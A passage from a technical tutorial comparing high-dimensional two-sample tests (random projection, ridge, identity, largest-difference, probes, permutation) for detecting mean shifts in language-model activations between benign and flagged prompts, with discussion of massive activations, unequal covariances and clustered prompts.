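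In the example with p = 4,096, 50 prompts per group and Σ = I, this test has 80% power when the squared mean shift is about 9, which puts the means 3 standard deviations apart. A single random projection needed a squared shift of 164. Noise alone gives ‖d‖² an average of 164 (the match is a coincidence) and a standard deviation of 3.6, so a squared shift of 9 raises its average by 2.5 standard deviations. The test uses the whole shift and doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

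With groups of equal size, T equals Bai and Saranadasa's numerator, and the two tests differ only in how they estimate its standard deviation. Chen and Qin nevertheless report a surprisingly large gap in power, 51% for their test and 40% for the older one, in a simulation with p = 500. In their simulations, the older test's estimate of tr(Σ²) was 39% too high on normal data, which would lower that test's power. But the estimate is unbiased for normal data, so the simulation code may contain an error. When Srivastava and colleagues ran both tests, the tests' power never differed by more than about two percentage points.

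The test takes its threshold from the normal distribution, which requires tr(Σ⁴) to be small compared with tr(Σ²)². This fails when one direction dominates the variance. T then behaves like a shifted chi-squared variable, and a test at level 0.05 rejects a true null hypothesis about 7% of the time. The equally correlated data of Ouyang and colleagues are close to this case. The test's error rates ranged from 6.1% to 8.9% on those data, compared with 4.6% to 6.5% when correlation faded with distance. A permutation test avoids the problem and needs little extra computation, because T depends only on the products between pairs of prompts, which a program can compute once and reuse for every shuffle.

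### One variance per neuron

Srivastava and Du (2008) keep the diagonal of S and set the other entries to zero, so the test divides each neuron's squared difference by that neuron's variance. The result doesn't depend on the neurons' units, and neurons with large values no longer dominate it. That could matter for activations. In the 2,496-dimensional state of a small language model, *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) found standard deviations from 1.05 to 11.3, so the variances differed by a factor of more than 100.

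The power formula is the same as for the identity, except that δᵀD⁻¹δ replaces ‖δ‖² and ‖R‖_F replaces ‖Σ‖_F. Here D is the diagonal matrix of variances and R is the correlation matrix. Correlation between neurons increases ‖R‖_F, which reduces power.

Dividing by each neuron's variance helps if the ten dominant directions are individual neurons. A squared shift of about 9 among the other neurons is then enough again. If each direction is instead spread over thousands of neurons, every neuron has a variance of about 3.4. Dividing by these nearly equal variances changes almost nothing, so the test behaves like the identity test.

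### A ridge term

Chen and colleagues (2011) add a constant λ > 0 to every diagonal entry of S. *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) gives their statistic for a single sample. With two samples, it becomes

$$d^\top(S+\lambda I)^{-1}d.$$

The eigenvalues of S + λI are all at least λ, so the inverse exists. A direction with sample variance s gets weight 1/(s + λ), which is 1/λ when s is zero and very small when s is large.

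According to *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026), a small λ gives a test close to Hotelling's, and a large λ gives one close to the identity test. The comparison with Hotelling's needs qualifying when p > n, because the classical Hotelling statistic does not exist. In that case, as λ approaches zero, the part of d in directions where S has no variance dominates the test statistic.

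Testing in the space where S has no variance is reasonable when a few directions dominate the variance, because S captures those directions fairly well and little of their noise remains in that space. Averaging T_k² over many projections has a similar effect, because the average gives little weight to the dominant directions and some weight to directions in which S has no variance.

The researcher has to choose λ. In *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, Li, Aue and colleagues (2016) choose the λ that maximises power against a specified class of shifts, then combine the best tests for several classes. Choosing the λ that gives the smallest p-value is another way of running many tests and reporting one, unless a permutation test repeats the choice in every shuffle.

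*Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* points out that heavy-tailed data can make the estimated mean and variance of the ridge statistic unstable. *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Testing for High Dimensional Data* (2026) replaces the sample means and covariance with versions that depend less on extreme observations. Its theory allows a fixed number of variances to grow in proportion to p, which many older results exclude.

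### The largest single difference

All the tests so far add up differences over many directions. Cai, Liu and Xia (2014) instead use only the largest difference. In the simplest version, the researcher computes a t statistic for every neuron and keeps the largest in absolute value. Another version first multiplies the data by an estimate of Σ⁻¹, which can make a shift in one neuron stand out from noise it shares with other neurons.

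With 4,096 neurons and 50 prompts per group, the largest t statistic must exceed about 4.6 to be significant at level 0.05. If a single neuron shifts by 1.1 standard deviations, its t statistic exceeds this threshold 80% of the time. The squared length of that shift is about 1.2, while the identity test needs 9. But if all the neurons shift equally, each must shift by about 0.2 standard deviations to be detected as often, which gives a squared length of roughly 180.

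Chen and Qin simulated this trade-off with 1,000 independent variables. They compared the identity test with separate t-tests using a Bonferroni correction, which amounts to testing the largest difference. Each affected variable shifted by about 0.93 standard deviations. With six affected variables and 30 observations per group, the t-tests had 84% power and the identity test had 41%. With 22 affected variables and 10 observations per group, the t-tests had 17% power and the identity test had 55%. They write that the identity test did better in the sparsest case, but their table shows this only for 10 observations per group.

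The published threshold works poorly with few prompts because it treats the standardised differences as normal, although they are t statistics, which have heavier tails. In simulations by Ouyang and colleagues with p = 2,000 and correlation that faded with distance, the error rate was 46.6% with groups of 10 and 15, and still 10.5% with 50 per group. Shuffling the labels would give a valid threshold here too.

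A researcher who doesn't know whether a shift is concentrated or spread out can run both kinds of test. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) proves that, under suitable conditions, the sum of squared differences and the largest difference become independent in large samples. The researcher can then combine the two p-values as if they came from separate data.

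### A direction learned from half of the prompts

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations. It can serve as a test of means if the researcher trains it on half of the prompts and tests it on the rest:

1. Split each group in half at random.
2. Use one half to fit a direction w, for example the difference between the two group means.
3. Project the held-out vectors onto w, which turns each into a single number.
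4. Compare the two held-out groups with an ordinary one-sided t-test.

The level is exact for normal data with a shared covariance matrix because w, like a random projection, is independent of the prompts being tested. The probe is a projection with k = 1 whose row comes from other prompts instead of a random number generator.

In the example with Σ = I, this leaves 25 prompts per group for fitting and 25 for testing. The fitted direction is mostly noise, because the noise in the difference between the training means has a squared length of about 328. The test still has 80% power at a squared shift of about 13, which is roughly √2 times what the identity test needs with all the prompts and much less than the 164 needed for a random direction in 49 dimensions.

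Many researchers report held-out accuracy instead of a t statistic. With 50 held-out prompts, a probe must classify at least 32 correctly to beat guessing at level 0.05. Using accuracy raises the required squared shift to about 18, because accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each prompt falls, not how far from it.

Two papers found that tests based on classification accuracy lose some power. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that, for normal data with a known covariance matrix, these tests can detect shifts of the smallest order of magnitude that any test can detect. In its simulations, however, their power stayed below the theoretical optimum. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) found that held-out accuracy had less power than Hotelling's test in a setting where Hotelling's test can be computed.

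The method used to train the probe plays the same role as M. A difference-of-means probe corresponds to the identity test, and if there are dominant directions, the probe's direction is mostly noise from them. A linear discriminant with a ridge term suppresses that noise. A probe has the advantage of returning a direction, which the researcher can inspect or apply to new prompts. However, its p-value depends on the random split, much as the p-value from one random projection depends on the seed.

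### Why principal components can lose the shift

Another common way to reduce p is principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions along which the data vary most. If the researcher fits the components to both groups together without using the labels, the F threshold is still exact for normal data with a shared covariance matrix. This is because the components depend only on the total scatter, which gives no information about group membership when the null hypothesis is true.

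This approach can have low power. In the combined data, a mean shift adds κ(1 − κ)‖δ‖² to the variance along its own direction. If that doesn't put the direction in the top k, the analysis may discard the shift along with the low-variance directions.

In the earlier example of two neurons with correlation 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). A shift of (1, −1) between equal groups raises the variance along (1, −1) to only 0.6. Keeping just the first principal component, (1, 1), therefore removes the entire shift, even though its squared size in covariance units was 20. If ten directions each had variance 1,000, a shift perpendicular to them would need a squared length of about 4,000 to appear among the top ten components.

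### When random projection wins

Lopes and colleagues compare their test with the identity test by *asymptotic relative efficiency*, the squared ratio of the terms added to −z_α in the two tests' power formulas. A value below 1 favours random projection.

For k = n/2, the ratio before squaring is

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F\,\Delta_k^2}.$$

By the earlier bound for randomly oriented shifts, Δ_k² is very likely to be at least ck‖δ‖²/tr(Σ), with c just below (1 − √(k/p))². Substituting this bound and squaring gives

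$$\text{relative efficiency}\;\le\;\frac{4}{c^2}\cdot\frac1n\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2}.$$

The last factor is the effective dimension. The random-projection test is therefore more powerful, with probability approaching 1, when n exceeds about 4/c² times the effective dimension. The constant 4/c² is close to 4 when k is much smaller than p, and about 6.4 for k = 49 and p = 4,096.

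Their corresponding theorem for the inverse diagonal requires n to exceed the same constant times

$$\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{p}\right)^2\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(D^{-1})}{\lVert R\rVert_F}\right)^2.$$

If the neurons are uncorrelated, this quantity is at least p, so the condition fails when neurons far outnumber prompts. Random projection then has no guaranteed advantage, because the diagonal of Σ determines the whole matrix.

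Both theorems also require the earlier condition that the average variance is small compared with √k times the smallest. Suppose the variances fall off as 1, 2^−ν, 3^−ν and so on. For ν > 1, the effective dimension stays bounded as p grows, which favours random projection, but the average variance is of order p^(ν−1) times the smallest. With ν = 1.5 and p = 4,096, p^(ν−1) is 64, well above √k = 7 for k = 49, so the proof doesn't apply.

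### Real shifts are not random

The theorems average over all orientations of the shift δ. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 0.24% of its squared length in any given set of ten directions. Averaging over orientations therefore amounts to assuming that the shift avoids the dominant directions.

A real difference between benign and flagged prompts could easily violate this assumption. Flagged prompts might tend to be longer, for example, or come from a different subject area. Length and subject also vary widely among benign prompts, so they may account for some of the dominant directions. In Llorente-Saguer's models, only 2% of the squared shift lay along the direction of greatest variance, but that is around twenty times what a random direction in a thousand dimensions would give.

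*A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means* (Li, Qiu and Li, 2017) shows that, under certain conditions, the true Σ⁻¹, if known, would give the highest statistical power among tests that transform the data by some power of Σ and add up squared differences. The result needs conditions partly because a test's power depends on how the difference in means is oriented relative to the directions in which the data vary most.

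### The order reverses

Suppose again that ten directions have variance 1,000 and the other 4,086 have variance 1. Then ‖Σ‖_F is about 3,163 instead of 64. The power formula for the identity test gives a required squared shift of about 450, or closer to 490 if the threshold accounts for the skewness of T.

The table compares the squared mean shifts needed for 80% power at level 0.05. The figures are approximate and assume accurate thresholds, such as those from a permutation test.

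| Test | Σ = I | Shift in a quiet direction | Shift in a dominant direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 9 | 490 | 650 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 9 | 25 | 700 |
| One random projection, k = 49 | 164 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Average over many projections | 10 | 50 | 700 |
| True Σ⁻¹, if it were known | 9 | 9 | 9,000 |

For a shift in a low-variance direction, one random projection now outperforms the identity test by more than a factor of two. The effective dimension is about 20, so the theorem guarantees this ordering when n is at least 126. Here n is 98, but the theorem's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the ordering can hold for smaller n.

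If the shift lies in a dominant direction, the identity test is again the most sensitive. It needs the means to be about 0.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.5 for one projection. The test that uses the true Σ⁻¹ is the least sensitive because it gives equal weight to 4,096 directions after rescaling, so a shift of a few standard deviations in one of them is hard to detect.

The ridge test does well in every column. S captures most of the noise from the dominant directions, but about 4% of their variance leaks into directions where S has no variance, which is why the ridge test needs 25 instead of 9 for a quiet shift. The test also keeps some sensitivity to shifts in the dominant directions. The example favours the method because the gap between large and small variances is wide and λ = 1 is a good choice.

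### Measured effective dimensions

The comparison depends strongly on the effective dimension, which interpretability papers usually call the *participation ratio*. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured it in the residual stream of five 12-layer models with p = 768. It fell to roughly ten in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more at the last layer. For k = 49 and p = 768, the constant in the theorem is about 12.8, so a guaranteed advantage over the identity test would require n of about 128 in the middle layers and about 900 or more at the last. Two groups of 50 prompts give n = 98, which is too small for the guarantee in either case.

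Other measurements are higher. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports averages of 98 to 107 over the first five layers of successfully trained models, which also have 768 dimensions. It measures variation between the vectors for different tokens, which may differ from variation between prompts. The one-layer model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* reached 398 out of 2,496. All of these models are much smaller than the ones people monitor, and none of the figures comes from benign prompts at a fixed token position.

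A researcher can estimate the effective dimension from the prompts at hand, but not by replacing Σ with S, because S has at most n nonzero eigenvalues and the result can never exceed n. In the example with Σ = I, the estimate would be about 96, although the true value is 4,096. *Intention Collapse* (2026) checks whether the ratio depends on the number of examples by recomputing it with 25 to 200 examples.

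The numerator tr(Σ)² causes little trouble. For the denominator, Chen and Qin give Bai and Saranadasa's estimate,

$$\widehat{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2}=\frac{n^2}{(n+2)(n-1)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(S^2)-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)^2}{n}\right],$$

which is unbiased for normal data. With Σ = I and 100 prompts, its standard error is only about 2% of the true value. If a few directions dominate, the error is larger, but the estimate is still good enough to tell 20 from 2,000.

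### Results on synthetic data

Lopes and colleagues also ran the competing tests in the simulations described earlier, which had randomly oriented shifts, p = 200 and 50 vectors per group. They used five settings for Σ, ran each 500 times with a shift and 500 times without, and compared the tests' detection rates at equal false-alarm rates. The third column below gives the quantity used in their condition for the random-projection test to outperform the diagonal test.

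| Covariance | Effective dimension | Diagonal condition | Best test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrelated, variances fall slowly | 54 | 460,000 | Inverse diagonal |
| Uncorrelated, variances fall fast | 25 | 350,000 | Inverse diagonal |
| Correlated, variances fall slowly | 54 | 58 | One projection |
| Correlated, variances fall fast | 25 | 30 | One projection |
| 40 blocks of five correlated variables | 41 | 41 | One projection |

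Random projection beat the identity test in all five settings, even where n = 98 was less than twice the effective dimension. It lost to the diagonal test only when the variables were uncorrelated. Two kernel tests, which are designed to detect any difference between distributions, did not come first in any setting. These results are encouraging for random projection, but they may not carry over to 4,096 dimensions, since 49 dimensions are a quarter of 200 but only 1.2% of 4,096.

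The simulations of Srivastava and colleagues also show that the ranking of the tests by power depends on Σ. They used p = 200, 50 vectors per group and a shift in a quarter of the coordinates. With equal variances, the identity test had 76% power, the diagonal test 72% and their average over projections 62%. When the variances of the first 20 coordinates fell from 20 to 1, the diagonal test had 73% power, the average over projections 55% and the identity test 31%. The error in their simulated cutoff had little effect on these results, since their test had false-positive rates of 3.4% and 5.5%.

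### Results on cancer data

For the breast-cancer patients described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues report these rejection rates over 1,000 random draws from the two groups:

| Test | 20 and 15 patients | 50 and 30 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity, Bai and Saranadasa's version | 54.6% | 99.5% |
| Identity, Chen and Qin's version | 43.9% | 97.3% |
| Inverse diagonal, a later version | 5.1% | 60.4% |
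| Largest difference | 58.9% | 94.8% |
| One random projection | 21.6% | 62.2% |
| Cauchy combination of 50 projections | 55.0% | 99.6% |

The test with one projection performed far worse than both identity tests, so the relative-efficiency theorem is a poor guide here. Combining 50 projections eliminated the difference. The largest-difference test appears to perform well in the smaller samples, but its error rate there is far too high.

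The difference between the two identity tests suggests some caution about the winners. Bai and Saranadasa's version assumes that both groups have the same covariance matrix. If the smaller group varies more, its statistic is too large on average by

$$\left(\frac1{n_2}-\frac1{n_1}\right)\big[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_2)-\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_1)\big],$$

approximately, even when the means are equal. Chen and Qin's version does not have this bias. The projected tests also pool the covariances, so some of the combined test's lead over Chen and Qin's may come from a difference in spread. The colon data, which also have unequal groups, show the same pattern. Srivastava and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.002 from Bai and Saranadasa's test and 0.092 from Chen and Qin's.

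Lopes and colleagues measured false positives instead. They split data from three cancers into groups of about 50 patients and compared groups with the same cancer on sets of around 100 genes, which gave 504 comparisons with presumably no difference. At a significance level of 0.01, the test with one random projection rejected the null hypothesis in 0.8% of comparisons, the diagonal test in 3%, and both identity tests in more than 3%. The approximate thresholds of the tests without random projection are therefore a weakness on real data, but setting the thresholds by shuffling labels can largely fix this.

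### Choosing a test

The table below assumes permutation thresholds wherever no exact threshold is available. If the covariance structure is unknown, the ridge test and the average over many projections are the safest choices for a shift spread over many neurons. A researcher should choose the test before looking at the p-values.

| Test | Suitable covariance | Suitable shift | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
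| Identity | Similar variances, weak correlation | Spread over many neurons, or in a dominant direction | Dominant noise hides quiet shifts |
| Inverse diagonal | Neurons with very different variances, weak correlation | Spread over many neurons | Ignores correlation |
| Ridge | A few dominant directions | Spread over many neurons, including quiet directions | Requires a choice of λ |
| Largest difference | Weak correlation | Large, in a few neurons | Misses small shifts in many neurons |
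| Probe on held-out prompts | Depends on how the probe is trained | One that the probe can learn from half the prompts | Uses fewer prompts, depends on the split |
| Principal components | A few dominant directions | In those directions | Can discard quiet shifts |
| One random projection | Strong correlation, effective dimension well below n | Large, in a quiet direction | Loses most of the shift, depends on the seed |
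| Average over many projections | Equal variances or a few dominant directions | Spread over many neurons, including quiet directions | More computation |

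## When activations break the assumptions

The F threshold of the random-projection test is exact if the activation vectors are normal, both groups have the same covariance matrix, and the prompts are independent. Real activations meet none of these conditions exactly. Non-normal activations usually make the threshold only slightly less accurate, because projection makes data look more normal. Unequal covariances and related prompts can make it much less accurate, especially when k is large.

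### Why most projections look normal

Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal. To see why, let x be one prompt's activation vector minus the population mean. Its dot product with a row of independent standard normal weights is normal with variance ‖x‖². If we use the same row for a second prompt's centered vector x′, the two dot products have covariance xᵀx′. So if all the vectors have about the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, a random row turns them into numbers that look like independent draws from one normal distribution.

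Dümbgen and Zerial (*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, 2011) proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for most projections to look normal. As p grows, ‖X‖²/p must approach a constant, and XᵀX′/p must approach zero for two independent vectors X and X′. If the lengths still vary as p grows, most projections look like a mixture of normal distributions with the same centre and different variances, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The multivariate t distribution is a mixture of this kind, and the test with one projection kept its level on multivariate t data in simulations by Ouyang and colleagues.

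The cosine of the angle between two centred vectors is typically about one over the square root of the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 400, the cosine is 0.05, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Oskin found an effective dimension of 10 in the middle layers of small models. The cosine is then about 0.3, and a projection may keep some of the shape of the dominant directions.

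There is also a limit on k. Meckes (2011) proved in *Projections of probability distributions* that, under mild conditions, typical k-dimensional projections are close to normal if k is below 2 log p / log log p, and that this limit is the best possible. For p = 4,096 the limit is about 8, but that is only a rough guide because the result concerns growth rates. Arnese and Lacker (2026) recall in *Approximate independence of typical marginals of high-dimensional probability measures* that k can grow like a power of p if the data have a log-concave density. This class includes the normal distribution and excludes anything with several separate clumps.

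The recommended k of 49 is far above 8, but the test doesn't require a result as strong as Meckes's theorem. The theorem describes the whole projected distribution for a typical fixed P, whereas the false positive rate for a researcher who draws P at random is an average over P. Each of the k rows of P gives an independent set of numbers with the same covariances xᵀx′. If the centred vectors of the prompts being tested were exactly perpendicular and equally long, then over random draws of P, T_k² would therefore follow the F distribution exactly for any k up to n.

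In Meckes's counterexample, each vector has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to √p or −√p. With p = 4,096, there are only 8,192 possible vectors, so their projections to 49 dimensions are isolated points, far from normally distributed. The test's false positive rate would still be close to its level, because among 100 such vectors, only about one pair on average has its nonzero coordinate in the same position, and all the other pairs are perpendicular.

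Choosing k neurons at random does not have this effect. Arnese and Lacker prove that, under certain conditions, the coordinates in a small random subset are close to independent. But each coordinate keeps its own distribution, so a skewed neuron stays skewed. This is another reason that Thulin's version of the test, which uses random subsets, needs its permutation threshold.

### Massive activations

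A few huge coordinates can break Diaconis and Freedman's conditions. Dümbgen and Zerial show that when coordinates are independent but have different variances, typical projections become normal only if the largest variance is small compared with the number of coordinates. If one coordinate has variance 40,960 and the other 4,095 have variance 1, a typical random projection gets about 90% of its variance from the large coordinate, and its distribution takes on that coordinate's shape.

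Language models often have such coordinates. *Massive activations* are single values in a token's activation vector that are far larger than the rest. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for them in 24 recent models using 5,000 texts. They applied an existing definition, under which a value must exceed 100 and also be more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. The largest activation differed enormously between models:

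| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 |

A huge activation does no harm if it is the same for every prompt, because it cancels from the difference between the means and adds nothing to the covariance. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as largely unaffected by the input, like a constant built into the network. The token that carries them is typically the first one, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that its properties are highly consistent across inputs and layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models received a separate channel for their answers, the outlier reappeared there, again at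 the first token and in a fixed dimension.

Recording only the last token therefore avoids most of the problem, but averaging over all tokens does not. Suppose the first token has an activation of 17,664 in one coordinate, and the other tokens have small values there. The average is about 353 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 177 for a prompt of 100. The average in this coordinate now depends mainly on the prompt's length, and it varies far more between prompts than the averages in other coordinates. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) discards the first token before averaging to avoid such effects.

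Rounding also adds variation. In the bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers around 17,664 are 128 apart. An almost constant activation of this size may round up for one prompt and down for another, a jump about 40 times the size of an ordinary coordinate. Deleting the affected coordinates from every vector removes this variation, provided the researcher chooses them without looking at the group labels.

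When k = 1, whether one prompt with a huge activation can cause a rejection depends on the group sizes. The outlier shifts its group's mean but also inflates the estimated variance. With 50 prompts per group, the t statistic approaches 1 as the outlier grows, well below the threshold of 1.98. With 20 flagged and 80 benign prompts, an outlier in the flagged group brings the t statistic to 2.03, which is enough to reject. With the same groups and k = 49, the outlier affects only one of 49 dimensions. It adds about 6 to a statistic that averages 100 under the null hypothesis, and the rejection threshold is 154.

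### Calibration on clumped data and gene expression

Lopes and colleagues tested how accurate the threshold is when the data are far from normal. They repeated one of the simulations described earlier, but drew each group from a mixture of three normal distributions with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Both groups had the same mean. The random-projection test's false positive rate differed slightly from its nominal level, while the rates of the two identity tests and the diagonal test were much further off. Heavy-tailed distributions gave similar results.

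Lopes and colleagues placed the clumps separately for each group, so the two groups also had different covariance matrices. This makes the simulation a harder case for the tests than it first appears. But three clumps lie in a plane, and two such planes span at most four dimensions, so the clumps left at least 45 of the 49 projected dimensions unaffected. The competing tests add up squared differences without rescaling the dominant directions, so distances between clumps can account for most of the value of their statistics.

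The same paper's gene-expression study comprised 1,680 comparisons. Besides the 504 same-cancer comparisons described earlier, there were 1,176 between patients with different cancers. All the tests for means gave every different-cancer comparison a smaller p-value than any same-cancer comparison. They therefore ranked the comparisons equally well and differed only in how accurate their p-values were:

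| Threshold for the p-value | One random projection | Srivastava and Du's diagonal test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 |

The entries are false positive rates among the 504 same-cancer comparisons. The projection test rejected about 4 comparisons at the first threshold and none at the second, while the diagonal test rejected about 15 and about 10. The diagonal test's p-values are clearly too small. The evidence that the projection test's p-values are accurate is weaker than 504 independent comparisons would provide, because these came from only 36 pairs of groups, each tested on 14 gene sets. The sets also had about 98 genes on average, so projecting to 49 dimensions kept about half the original number of dimensions, compared with 1.2% for 4,096 neurons.

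Ouyang and colleagues point out that the F distribution is generally not exact when the data are not normal. For a fixed k, the threshold becomes accurate as the number of prompts, n, grows, but this argument does not cover a k that grows with n. For k = 49 and n = 98, support for the threshold comes from the geometry of projections and from simulations.

### Unequal covariances

Flagged prompts may vary more than benign ones, for example because they come from many different attacks. Suppose k = 1, so the test is an ordinary two-sided t-test. Suppose also that there are 20 flagged prompts with variance 4 and 80 benign prompts with variance 1, and that the true means are equal.

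The difference between the sample means has variance 4/20 + 1/80 = 0.2125. The test estimates it from the pooled variance, which averages

$$\frac{19\cdot4+79\cdot1}{98}\approx1.58.$$

Multiplying the pooled variance by 1/20 + 1/80 gives about 0.099, less than half the true variance of the difference. The pooled variance gives the benign prompts more weight because there are more of them, but the flagged prompts contribute most of the uncertainty in the difference. The estimated standard error is about 0.68 times the true one, so the test rejects when the difference exceeds about 1.35 true standard errors instead of 1.98. This happens about 18% of the time, although the nominal level is 5%.

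A larger k makes this much worse. The approximate false positive rates below are for normally distributed data where one group's covariance matrix is a multiple of the other's.

| Prompts (flagged, benign) | Variances (flagged, benign) | k = 1 | k = 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 80 | 4, 1 | 18% | 95% |
| 20, 80 | 1, 4 | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 50, 50 | 4, 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 50, 50 | 2, 1 | 5% | 8% |

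With k = 49, T_k² combines differences in 49 dimensions, so its spread is only about 30% of its average. The threshold of 154 is about 1.5 times the average of 100. In the first row of the table, the underestimated variance raises the average to about 260, and nearly every data set exceeds the threshold. If the group with more prompts is the more variable one, the test overestimates the variance and loses most of its power.

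Researchers often recommend equal group sizes as a protection against unequal variances. With 50 prompts in each group, the pooled variance gives the right standard error on average, and this is enough when k = 1. It is not enough when k = 49, because the inverse of the covariance matrix also depends on how noisy the estimate is. If one group has much larger variance, about half of the vectors supply most of the information in S. For k = n/2 and variances v₁ and v₂, a large-sample calculation shows that the average of T_k² increases by the factor

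$$\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\sqrt{v_1v_2}},$$

which is 1.25 when one variance is four times the other. With equal groups and a k of about 5, the false positive rate would be only about 6%.

Another solution is to stop pooling the two groups' covariances. For k = 1, Welch's t-test estimates the variance of the difference as s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂, where s₁² and s₂² are the two groups' sample variances, and adjusts the degrees of freedom. In the example with 20 and 80 prompts, this reduces the degrees of freedom from 98 to about 21 and brings the false-positive rate back close to 5%. For larger k, the corresponding statistic has no exact threshold. Chen and Qin's test also allows unequal covariances, but it does not rescale by the covariance matrix.

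For normal data, there is an exact solution that keeps Hotelling's statistic. The researcher randomly divides the 80 benign prompts into 20 sets of four and subtracts each set's average from a different flagged prompt. The 20 resulting vectors D₁, …, D₂₀ are independent, and they all have the same covariance matrix, whatever the covariance matrices of the two groups are. Their mean is zero exactly when the two population means are equal. After projection, the one-sample version of Hotelling's test applies:

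$$m\,(P\bar D)^\top\big(PS_DP^\top\big)^{-1}P\bar D\;\ge\;\frac{k(m-1)}{m-k}\,F^{\,1-\alpha}_{k,\;m-k},$$

where m is the number of differences, here 20, and S_D is their sample covariance. The average difference uses every prompt and equals the difference between the group means. The cost is in the covariance estimate, which has 19 degrees of freedom instead of 98, so k must be at most 19. The p-value also depends on how the random division turns out.

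### Prompts that are not separate samples

The formulas treat 100 prompts as 100 independent pieces of information. Prompts often come in clusters instead, such as paraphrases of one request or variations on one template. If each cluster has m prompts and the correlation between two prompts in a cluster is ρ, the variance of a group's mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_1}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets shows how much the clusters increase the variance. Suppose each group has 50 prompts, made up of five paraphrases of each of ten requests, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is then 3, so the 50 prompts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. A test with k = 1 that ignores the clusters rejects a true null hypothesis about 27% of the time. With k = 49 and the same correlation in every direction, T_k² averages about 440, and the test almost always rejects a true null hypothesis.

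Tokens from the same prompt are not independent samples, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Taking 100 tokens from each of 50 prompts per group gives 10,000 activation vectors, enough to make the sample covariance matrix S invertible with 4,096 neurons. But if tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.2, the variance of a group's mean is 20.8 times what it would be with independent tokens, so each prompt's 100 tokens provide about as much information as five independent ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare each text as a whole.

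Clusters are not always obvious, because a shared format can make prompts' activations similar even when their subjects differ. Zhu and colleagues collected 51 descriptions of depression symptoms from six clinical sources. In a pilot experiment, the model's activations for one source's descriptions were separate from those for all the others, whatever the symptoms, because that source used bullet points. They then had a language model rewrite all the descriptions in a uniform style.

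The simplest remedy is to average the activation vectors in each cluster and treat the average as one observation. In the example with paraphrases, this leaves ten vectors per group. Another remedy is a permutation test that moves whole clusters between the groups. If all five paraphrases of a request share a label in each shuffle, the shuffled statistics vary as much as the original statistic would under the null hypothesis.

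This requires enough clusters. With three clusters per group, there are 20 ways to split them, and since swapping the two groups does not change T_k², at least two of the 20 give the highest value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. With four clusters per group it is 2/70, or about 0.03. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) faced an extreme case of this in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, which studies how activations change while a model is fine-tuned for one of three objectives. At each checkpoint they drew 64 overlapping subsamples of the prompts. They did not treat these as independent, so they shuffled whole training runs instead. With one run per objective, a shuffle only renames the three runs and leaves the statistic unchanged. They therefore repeated the training with three random seeds for three of the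 models, which gives nine runs per model and 280 distinct ways to divide them into three groups of three.

If every template has both a benign and a flagged version, the researcher should swap the labels only within each template. Differences between templates then cancel, and ten templates are enough to give 1,024 labellings.

### What a permutation test guarantees

The permutation procedure given earlier for the averaged T_k² works with any statistic that compares two groups. It shuffles the labels, among whole clusters if there are any, and counts how often the recomputed statistic is at least as large as the observed one. If the benign and flagged activation vectors come from exactly the same distribution, every labelling is equally likely to produce the largest statistic, so the true labelling ranks among the top 5% with probability at most 5%. This holds even with massive activations,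 and it doesn't require normality, a large sample or an invertible Σ. After each shuffle, however, the program must repeat every step that uses the labels, such as choosing the layer with the largest difference.

The guarantee assumes equal distributions, not just equal means. In the example with 20 flagged prompts of variance 4 and 80 benign prompts of variance 1, shuffling mixes the two variances, so the shuffled differences in means have a variance of about 0.1, while the true difference has a variance of 0.2125. A permutation test based on the difference in means therefore rejects about 18% of the time, just like the pooled t-test. With k = 49, the shuffled values of T_k² average about 100, while the unshuffled value averages about 260.

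A rejection in such a case is correct, because the distributions differ, but it does not show that the means differ. For k = 1, dividing the difference by Welch's standard error in every shuffle fixes this in large samples. The same approach works for larger k if k is small compared with the sizes of both groups, which rules out k = 49 with 20 flagged prompts.

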